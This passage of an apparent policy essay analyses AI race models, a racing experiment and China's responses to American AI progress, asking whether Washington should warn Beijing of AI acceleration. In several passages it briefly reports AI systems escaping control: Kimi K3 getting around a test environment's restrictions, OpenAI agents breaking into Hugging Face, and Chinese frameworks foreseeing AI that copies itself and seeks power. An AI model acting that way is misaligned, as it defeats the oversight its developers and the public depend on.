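In both of those models, somebody always builds the AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask instead when two competitors would stop. Their players are companies, though they suggest in a footnote that the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company develops its technology at a steady speed until it stops for good. While either is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

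A company deciding whether to continue development weighs how fast it would raise profits if its rival stayed where it was against the hazard, which is the probability of a disaster per year. If development would raise profits by 10% a year, the company continues when the hazard is 6% and stops once it passes 10%.

If each company can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past this point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and find that carrying on alone isn't worth the danger either. That point is still later than the two would choose together, because each counts the business it takes from the other as a gain.

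A delay in noticing that a rival has stopped can undo this. Until the rival notices, the company that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because the rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, neither company would gain by being the only one to stop, so racing forever becomes self-enforcing and disaster is certain.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, endless racing becomes self-enforcing only if the average delay exceeds 15 years. The example assumes that a company's own progress raises its profits at 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25% a year, and the company discounts future profits at 10% a year. It also assumes that the technology is extremely dangerous, causing one disaster a year on average if development continues.

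This limit is so loose because stopping is worth far more than racing if the rival stops too. Measured in years of current profit, an immediate stop by both companies is worth 10, racing forever is worth about 1.2, and stopping alone without ever being noticed is worth 0.7. With an average delay of 15 years, the rival has only a one in sixteen chance of noticing before a disaster, but that is just enough to make stopping as good as racing. For a more impatient company that discounts the future at 50% a year, the limit falls to three years.

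Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company might be facing a rival that will never stop. They call such a rival "crazy", though a government that simply didn't believe in the danger would act the same way. The outcome depends on how likely each company thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With little trust, neither company ever stops and disaster is certain.
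- With moderate trust, the companies may both stop at an agreed moment or both race forever, and either outcome is self-enforcing.
- With a lot of trust, a company is willing to stop first, and two rational companies become less likely to race forever the more they trust each other.

Faster news of a stop can make the race more dangerous before it makes it safer. Suppose that, in the same example, each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the two can still agree to stop on the same day, because a rational company would rather stop than run a deadly risk for years by secretly continuing until it had proof that the other had stopped.

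If the average delay is between about 7 and 28 months, waiting for proof becomes more attractive. Each company wants the other to stop first, so neither stops and disaster is certain. If the average delay is below about 7 months, a company can stop first and count on a rational rival to follow soon enough.

With these numbers, this trap exists only if each side puts the chance that the other is rational at between roughly 7% and 12%. If trust is lower, there is no agreement for faster news to undo, and if it is higher, faster news never makes an endless race certain. Still, the example suggests that two very suspicious governments could be worse off with a monitoring system that reports after a year than with none.

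Here, Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when a competitor learns that the other has stopped. A warning about AI acceleration would instead tell Beijing that the Americans are speeding up, so the model doesn't address it. The model becomes relevant if Washington restrains its own companies and wants Beijing to know.

### Progress that stays inside the company

A second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also lets competitors pause and start again, as real ones can. Two companies, again profit-seeking, can change speed whenever they like, while safety research advances at its own fixed pace. Disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. The companies can race, or they can pace themselves so that AI never gets ahead. Fudenberg and Koh again think the results might apply to the United States and China.

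The outcome depends on the hazard of getting ahead of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of AI development. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep up a steady pace together, because either would do better to race whatever the other did. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is self-enforcing but always racing is not. Between those two values, both pacing and always racing are self-enforcing.

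Suppose α is 60% a year, β is 40%, and safety research moves at half of AI's top speed. The two values are then 10% and 30%. With a hazard of 5% a year, the companies race. At 20%, they are in something like a trust dilemma, since each will hold back if it expects the other to. At 40%, a company would slow down at least for a while, even against a rival that always raced. If safety research moved at three quarters of AI's top speed, the two values would fall to 5% and 15%. Pacing would be easier because the companies would give up less by waiting for safety to catch up. This is an argument for including safety methods in a disclosure, as long as they don't also help the rival build more capable AI.

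In the model so far, each company can see how advanced the other's AI is. Real companies keep their newest AI systems to themselves for months, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and releasing it. A company that breaks an agreement to pace can then race unseen for the length of the delay. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first company has a lead the rival can't close.

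With the numbers above and future profits discounted at 30% a year, their formula implies that the companies can still keep pace with a delay of up to about 2.9 years if the hazard is 20% a year, but only about six months if it is 12%. They can't keep pace with any delay if the hazard is below 10%, and can do so with any delay if it is above 30%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is real but moderate, because the companies then have just enough reason to cooperate and a hidden lead can easily outweigh it.

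Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company, as METR does, could shorten the delay. Regular briefings between governments on unreleased models might have the same effect if each side could check what the other said. This is a better case for disclosure than the 2013 model offers, but it assumes that both sides already have something to gain from holding back. A single briefing about how fast American AI is improving would not be enough, because the mechanism depends on each side expecting to catch any later cheating quickly.

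The model makes secrecy look safer than it is by assuming that a hidden AI creates neither profit nor danger until its developer releases it. But if a company lost control of a system it was using to do research, the disaster could begin before anyone outside knew the system existed.

### What people do when they race

All these models assume that the players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) watched real people play a simple race for small amounts of money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, across 172 pairs. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a test of the rules.

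Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the players shared the points if they were level.

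A player who won the race could still lose all the earnings from it. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 60% for some pairs and 90% for others. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing the earnings. Players could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

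Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held up. From the second round on, players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. A third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, chose it 64% of the time.

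When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. Players who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, the estimates pointed slightly the other way, with more risk-taking by the player in front. These findings were all exploratory, and a new experiment would need to confirm them.

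Even if falling behind makes people reckless, a laggard might still calm down when it sees a large gap. Players rarely fell hopelessly behind, because the race was short and an unsafe move gained only half a step on a safe one. An honest briefing could provoke China to take risks if the gap looks closable, or discourage it from taking them if the gap looks hopeless.

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment can't show whether disclosure itself makes a race more dangerous, because every player saw the same information. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everyone. And the players were individuals competing for a few pounds, with no advisers and no country to defend. Still, the finding on imitation matters to a sender, because a warning that American companies are skipping precautions to go faster might do more to make Chinese companies skip them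 than news that the Americans are ahead.

### When the news changes the prize and the danger

The formal models cover different kinds of disclosure. In the 2013 and 2023 models, rivals learn each other's capability. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company learns that its rival has stopped, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it learns, sooner or later, what its rival has built in private. All of them assume that the players already know how valuable the prize is and how dangerous the technology is. A warning of AI acceleration would change a rival's beliefs about both.

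*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assigns a country a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W measures how much winning matters. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, and racing alone would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 90% but bring a 15% chance of a disaster worth 0. If both hold back, each can expect 1 − 0.5W. A country that races alone can expect 0.85 × (1 − 0.1W), which is better if W is above about 0.36. If the chance of disaster were 40%, W would have to be above about 0.91. News that superintelligence is close might raise a government's estimates of both W and the danger.

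The stopping condition in *Racing to Ruin* shows how these changes can offset each other. In one version, the hazard starts at some level and grows steadily, at 40% a year in this example. Companies that can see each other then stop, at the latest, after

2.5 × ln(gain from development ÷ starting hazard)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose development raises a company's profits at 80% a year and the hazard starts at 20%. The ratio is 4, and the companies stop after at most 3.5 years. Suppose next that they receive a warning and revise both figures upwards:

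| What the companies believe | Gain from development | Starting hazard | Latest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 20% | 3.5 years |
| Mostly a warning of danger | 120% | 40% | 2.7 years |
| Mostly news of a bigger prize | 160% | 30% | 4.2 years |
| Both figures double | 160% | 40% | 3.5 years |

Only the ratio matters here. A briefing that describes astonishing progress and mentions the risks in passing would probably delay the stop, even if it was entirely true. The same facts could lead to an earlier stop if the evidence of danger made the stronger impression.

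Even a frightening warning can backfire if the systems companies have already built remain dangerous after everybody stops improving them. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider this case and find that a company then compares the gain from development with a different quantity, the yearly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard.

Suppose the discount rate is 5% a year, the hazard rises by two percentage points a year, and development raises profits by 15% a year. If the hazard is already 5%, profits must grow faster than 0.02 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05), or 20% a year, to justify continuing, so the company stops. If the hazard is 15%, the threshold falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or 10%, and the company continues. A higher existing hazard prolongs the race because a company that expects to lose everything soon has less reason to protect its future. A government wanting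 restraint should therefore stress how much more dangerous the next systems would be. If it persuaded its rival that existing systems had probably doomed everyone already, the rival would have little reason to stop.

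## How China has responded to signs of foreign AI progress

Formal models require an assumption about how a rival will interpret the news it gets. China's record since 2016 is direct evidence on that point, though imperfect, because the news came from demonstrations and company statements rather than from a foreign government.

### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player, in the town of Wuzhen. Chinese censors banned websites from showing the match against Ke live.

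*AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) described the effect on the Chinese armed forces a few weeks later. The military, which had usually drawn its lessons from other countries' wars, held high-level seminars on Lee's defeat at Go. Its strategists took the defeat as proof that AI could one day help to command troops. Some expected combat to become so fast that keeping a person in charge of each decision would be a handicap. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military leadership's science and technology commission, believed that AI would bring a profound military revolution.

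AlphaGo's wins were weak evidence about war because Go, unlike war, has fixed rules and lets players see the whole board. Xiao (2025) found that Chinese military writers also treated a private firm's capability as American state power. DeepMind was a London company owned by Google, and it had not built AlphaGo for the Pentagon. The writers' suspicion had some basis, though, since Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage later in 2017.

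The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, two months after Ke Jie lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Under the plan, China was to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (then about $150 billion).

Much of the plan was already under way, so it was not simply China's answer to AlphaGo. In June, Kania listed several national plans that involved AI, a national deep learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu, and a large research programme called "AI 2.0". *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the plan to economic strategy. Chinese leaders wanted new sources of growth, and state-led development had recently worked well in 5G mobile networks.

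The growth in funding for Chinese AI start-ups is also hard to attribute to AlphaGo. These companies received 11% of global equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48% in 2017, when American ones received 38%. But the government's AI plan came out more than halfway through 2017, and much of the funding came from private investors, some of them foreign. The government had set up its first venture capital funds in 2005 and was adding more than 200 a year by the mid-2010s. According to Singer and Sheehan, the plan redirected this existing system towards AI.

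AlphaGo probably helped China's AI researchers win over the country's leaders, much as the folder of American press articles helped Korolev. AlphaGo's effect on Chinese military thinking is much clearer than its effect on spending.

### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is better evidence that falling behind changes Chinese policy. Many Communist Party officials had believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. Singer and Sheehan argue that this confidence made them more willing to crack down on technology companies starting in 2020. ChatGPT showed these officials that Chinese developers were behind.

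In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, drafted rules that required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of everything their models learned from or produced, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the rules before issuing them in July.

Singer and Sheehan see a recurring pattern in which Chinese leaders loosen their control of technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If they are right, a convincing warning that American AI was improving twice as fast as before would push Beijing towards fewer rules.

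However, Beijing had reasons besides ChatGPT to go easier on a promising industry. The economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, Washington restricted exports of the chips used to train large models that October, and youth unemployment passed 21% in June 2023. The rules dealt mainly with the information that chatbots give people, so relaxing them is also weak evidence that China would drop precautions against losing control of a powerful system.

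The CAC began to address that danger while China was still pushing its companies to catch up. In September 2024 it oversaw a safety framework that included the possibility that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese AI safety framework.

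### What Chinese developers made of the American warnings

In early June 2026 Anthropic announced that recent models such as Mythos had brought it closer to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself in a runaway cycle. The company wanted the world to be able to pause AI development.

Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that leading Chinese companies and researchers had also started to discuss self-improving systems. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be AI's biggest trend over the next year, and said that a practical way of achieving it was already in sight. She spoke three months before Anthropic's announcement, so she was not reacting to it. Her audience included senior policymakers, who therefore heard a Chinese developer present self-improving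 AI as an opportunity.

Anthropic was also a poor messenger. On 14 May it had published a policy paper urging Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, criticized the company for not advocating dialogue between the two countries. Within a month, Chinese readers had heard Anthropic call for both an option for everyone to pause and restrictions on China alone.

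A blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September shows how one Chinese developer thinks about the AI race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. He expected AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year, so he did not need METR to convince him that AI was taking over AI research, including his own job.

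Liu gave two reasons for carrying on. He said that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He also did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply with everyone, and wrote that Anthropic's control of it would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Zhang rightly calls the comparison abhorrent, but it is still informative, because fear of a German bomb led many physicists to join the Manhattan Project. Liu's case shows that a person can believe AI is accelerating, regret it, and keep racing because he fears who might win otherwise. More evidence of acceleration would not change Liu's mind and might make him work faster.

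Liu is one engineer and does not run DeepSeek, but his post spread widely, and several prominent Chinese outlets covered it sympathetically, including the state-owned Yicai. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. Most comments on Chinese technology forums supported him, and some dismissed talk of major AI risks as alarmism. People who comment on such posts rarely represent an industry, but Zhang has noticed the same change of mood more broadly. Chinese technologists used to think they shared their American colleagues' ambitions, but many now conclude that only hostility to China drives the Americans.

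Zhang describes a different problem among political analysts in Beijing, who explain what American AI executives do by looking at company accounts and opinion polls. This often works, but they miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. A Chinese acquaintance of Zhang's who works closely with AI researchers could hardly believe that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to lead in AI simply because he prefers democracy. Analysts who assume hidden motives will also look for them in a government's warning about AI acceleration.

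### The newspapers and the security minister

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for pacing AI development and for widening the American lead over China. Four days earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, so the Chinese press was not inclined to read the essay charitably.

The state newspaper Global Times responded with interviews, published in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted China's cooperation on pacing while trying to hold it back. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought technology companies gain from making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a company that governments regard as strategic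 infrastructure is worth more to investors. The newspaper also quoted American sceptics and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

Xiang's objection is harder for Americans to answer because it does not depend on Amodei's motives. Even a sincere government could send the same contradictory message by proposing mutual restraint while tightening chip controls.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, took American models much more seriously that same weekend. On 13 September he wrote in a government outlet that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas. Someone who read only the Global Times would have thought Beijing considered the Americans' claims sales talk. The two positions are compatible, because an official can fear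 Mythos as a hacking tool and still disbelieve Amodei's forecasts. But what newspapers print for the public is evidently a poor guide to what the security services think.

Chen was worried about what Americans could do to China with these models, while the CAC has focused more on what AI might do on its own. In September 2025 it published a longer framework with a more specific scenario, in which an AI system makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then seeks resources and power. An American warning about AI acceleration would describe something similar. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to be able to detect and block improper behaviour.

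Chinese regulators also have evidence from a Chinese model that AI can evade controls, so they do not have to rely on American claims. In August 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

Agencies in Beijing could therefore interpret the same warning differently, and Washington cannot choose which interpretation reaches Xi Jinping first. The warning might strengthen the case for precautions at the CAC, while Chen's ministry would be more likely to see a growing threat to Chinese networks.

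### Scholars who want cooperation

Some Chinese scholars have argued that China and the United States should tell each other more about AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had held fourteen rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, by June 2026. That month the centre published a collection of essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

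Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues that some dangers of advanced AI are too large for either country to handle alone. She worries that as systems become more autonomous, a government may mistake another country's malfunction for an attack. She wants the two countries to communicate better about major incidents and to discuss how to test models. Her colleague Sun Chenghao hopes they could come to see each other as sharing a risk, not only as competitors. He does not expect much openness about nuclear forces soon, and would start with less sensitive subjects.

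Qi Haotian is more pessimistic about military AI. He argues that each side fears falling behind, feels pressured by the other's new systems, and spends as much or more to catch up, so both could "win the race but lose security". He thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries hope to use AI to shift the balance in their favour, not just to preserve what they have.

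Qi also warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. A weaker side that doubted its weapons would survive might then feel it had to use them before they were destroyed. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect the loser of an AI race, but this is reassuring only if the loser believes it. Qi's essay suggests that some Chinese experts would not believe it.

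Scholars who write in English about cooperation are partly addressing foreigners, and these essays stay close to official Chinese policy. The scholars also share the general distrust of Anthropic. In September Xiao Qian told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his own company from Chinese competitors. So someone can want joint work on AI safety and still discount an American company's warning.

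Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, writes in the same collection that the United States began laying the groundwork for artificial general intelligence in 2016, with an Obama administration report on the future of AI. That report in fact advised that distant worries about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. Lu is a careful reader, but he saw more purpose in the report than it had, much as the CIA did with Sedov's commission on space travel in 1955.

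### What Xi wants

Xi has described AI both as a contest and as a danger. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) quotes him telling the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was a key strategic lever in the global competition over technology. In April 2025 he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he said that AI should "always remain under human control".

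The April 2025 remark followed a Chinese success, DeepSeek's release of R1 three months earlier. If Chinese leaders push harder after good news at home as well as after bad news from abroad, it will be hard to tell whether an American warning caused any increase in Chinese effort that follows it.

Experts disagree about whether China's leaders are trying to build artificial general intelligence. Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, thinks they have been since 2017, and cites a phrase in that year's plan about models and theory for general AI. Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept and that the country mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. The phrase Johnson cites counts against Lu's first claim, but a research topic in a long plan is not a national goal. Much of Johnson's later evidence is official language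 about AI agents and an "intelligent economy", which could just as well describe ordinary automation. Lu's account of the priorities seems closer to what the documents contain.

The likely effect of an American warning depends on which of them is right. If Johnson is right, China's leaders are already trying to build such systems, and a warning could change only how urgently they do it. If Lu is right, a warning could persuade them to pursue a goal they had not made a priority, as the American satellite announcement of 1955 did with Soviet leaders.

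### The talks of autumn 2026

Chinese leaders have at least shown they will listen. In September, Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchange candid and constructive. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round was due in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

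ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the two governments use different names for the same technology. The Chinese statement calls it AI, while the American one calls it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. An official in Beijing who did not know that the two terms meant the same thing could mistake a routine American briefing on "super intelligence" for news that the United States was about to build a machine far more intelligent than people.

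*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue in November cover?"), from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set fairly demanding goals for the talks. It called for the two sides to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It specifically mentioned models that escape or get out of control.

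These demands suggest real interest, since a government that wanted only good publicity would not ask for deadlines and penalties. A strict duty to report would also suit China, which would probably receive more information than it gave away. The most capable models are American, and the most serious known escape so far involved OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

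Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a looser arrangement on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release and keeping them under human control. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

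Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, nine days after Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI acceleration. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Some Chinese strategists had concluded the opposite from AlphaGo. Neither country has described how it would prove that it was complying. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary of other outlets' news, adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence and agreed on minimum safety measures, but gives no details of either.

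Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and BigGo Finance reports that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the summit. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next, still carried a note that the next round was set for that month. It is unclear whether officials held that round separately from the summit.

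Even a well-run incident channel might not suit a warning about AI acceleration, because METR measured a trend over a year and was unsure of its size, rather than reporting a single event such as a model's escape. The regular dialogue suits such news better because both governments have agreed to discuss risks there before anything goes wrong.

### How far these reactions predict the response to a private warning

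Most Chinese reactions in 2026 were to Anthropic, a company that competed with Chinese developers and lobbied for restrictions on them. A warning from the US government would be harder to dismiss, but it could work against restraint, because some of the calm in Beijing may come from disbelief. If Chinese military writers still see private companies' capabilities as state power, as Xiao found, they may already treat Anthropic's statements as partly official.

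Anthropic's statements and the replies to them were also public. A Global Times interview carries no risk for the Chinese government and doesn't commit it to anything. Stalin's apparent indifference at Potsdam misled even Churchill, and foreigners who read Chinese newspapers have much less evidence of what officials think. In private, Chinese officials could ask questions, request evidence and admit to being worried without seeming weak.

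A private warning could also include an offer. Anthropic could recommend a pause but could not promise that the United States would join one. The Chinese commentators who called its proposals one-sided were therefore judging a message that lacked such an offer, which would have been the part most likely to change their minds.

Statements also come long before spending. Luo's speech, Chen's article and Liu's post reveal attitudes, not decisions to buy chips, build data centres or reassign researchers. The State Council's plan came sixteen months after Lee Sedol's defeat. If Beijing took as long to respond to Anthropic's announcement of June 2026, its plan would appear in October 2027.

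## Whether to protect the lead or share the warning: the strategists' dispute

Few American strategists have written directly about warning China of AI acceleration. Most have written about how big a lead the United States needs and when it should negotiate, but their answers imply disclosure policies that range from saying nothing until the race is almost won to briefing Chinese officials now.

### Win first, then offer a deal

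Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting the lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He argues that if superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive.

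He also thinks the lead makes development safer. Developers may need to stop for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they can still control their systems. A country two years ahead could stop for that long, but one only two months ahead would probably rush on for fear of being overtaken.

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments would be tempted to cheat. A government that took AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of weapons, so a cheat would have gained little by building some more, but a cheat who secretly restarted an AI project might gain a permanent lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is similarly pessimistic,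 rating China's willingness to make and keep strong AI safety commitments as low.

Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear the United States would win decisively. The Americans would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology.

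He does not discuss warning China, but his plan implies that the United States would say nothing about AI acceleration until the deal is ready, and then prove that its lead is insurmountable. That silence would achieve little if, as he expects, Chinese leaders notice the leaps in capability themselves and respond with an all-out programme. The secrets he most wants to protect are algorithms and trained models, and a warning would not need to include either.

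The timing is the weakest part of the plan. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner predicts a strong incentive to disable an enemy's data centres in the limited time before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. Chinese leaders would thus learn that they were about to lose just when an attack made the most sense. He hopes that the offer would prevent this, but a promise of noninterference is not credible from a country about to become overwhelmingly strong. His precedent doesn't help much either, because American aid with civilian nuclear power helped persuade many weaker countries not to build bombs but did not stop the Soviet Union or China.

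His best reply is that China would have no better option. Attacking a nuclear power could ruin China, while the deal would leave its government in place. If China was never going to honour an early agreement, an American government that gave up its lead to get one would have no protection left.

### Slow down, but only as far as the lead allows

Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's fear of a Chinese lead but wants to slow down anyway. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to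 coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*, the essay also says that democracies can slow down by themselves only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The two positions fit together because the further behind China stays, the more time American companies have for safety work.

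If the lead is nine months, this rule allows nine months of delay in total, however the developers divide it up. But it is hard to say how long the lead is or will be. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), Anthropic said in a May 2026 policy paper that the right policies could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In July, however, the company warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If they are, the amount of time American companies can spend on delay is shrinking.

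The lead might also shrink more slowly than the rule assumes. The 2026 essay *America First* discusses whether the United States could slow down alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. But nobody knows how heavily they depend on copying, and they would have a strong reason to learn to do without it.

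In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He welcomed the new incident hotline with China and wanted more coordination on safety, but he also wanted to keep the export controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answered people who say China makes caution impossible by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

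Amodei has not spelled out what Washington should tell Beijing, but his position seems to imply that it should share evidence of danger and withhold anything that would help China catch up. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that without very strong evidence of danger, both countries would have good reasons to keep going. He has already published the bare fact of AI acceleration.

Chinese commentators objected that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. His best defence is that countries have done both before. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the talks on missile defences, and the Soviets still signed the 1972 treaty. But that treaty gave both countries the same limits, whereas under Amodei's proposal the Americans would slow down only while they stayed ahead.

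The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks his rule doesn't allow nearly enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The Americans would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

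Such a pause would be a much more informative signal than a briefing, because an American government bent on dominance would be very reluctant to give up the time. Anthropic's own gesture in November was a far smaller sacrifice. The company delayed its next big training run by six weeks but continued its research, and the AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

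### Talk while the race is close

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib drew the opposite lesson from China's progress. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to call off the race.

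Whether both countries prefer a truce depends on the size of the lead. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to either country, the present balance of power 70, and being dominated 0. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 50 to each, so both prefer a truce. If the United States has a 90% chance, racing is worth 90 to it and 10 to China, so the United States prefers to race. With these values, both countries want a truce only while neither has more than a 70% chance of winning.

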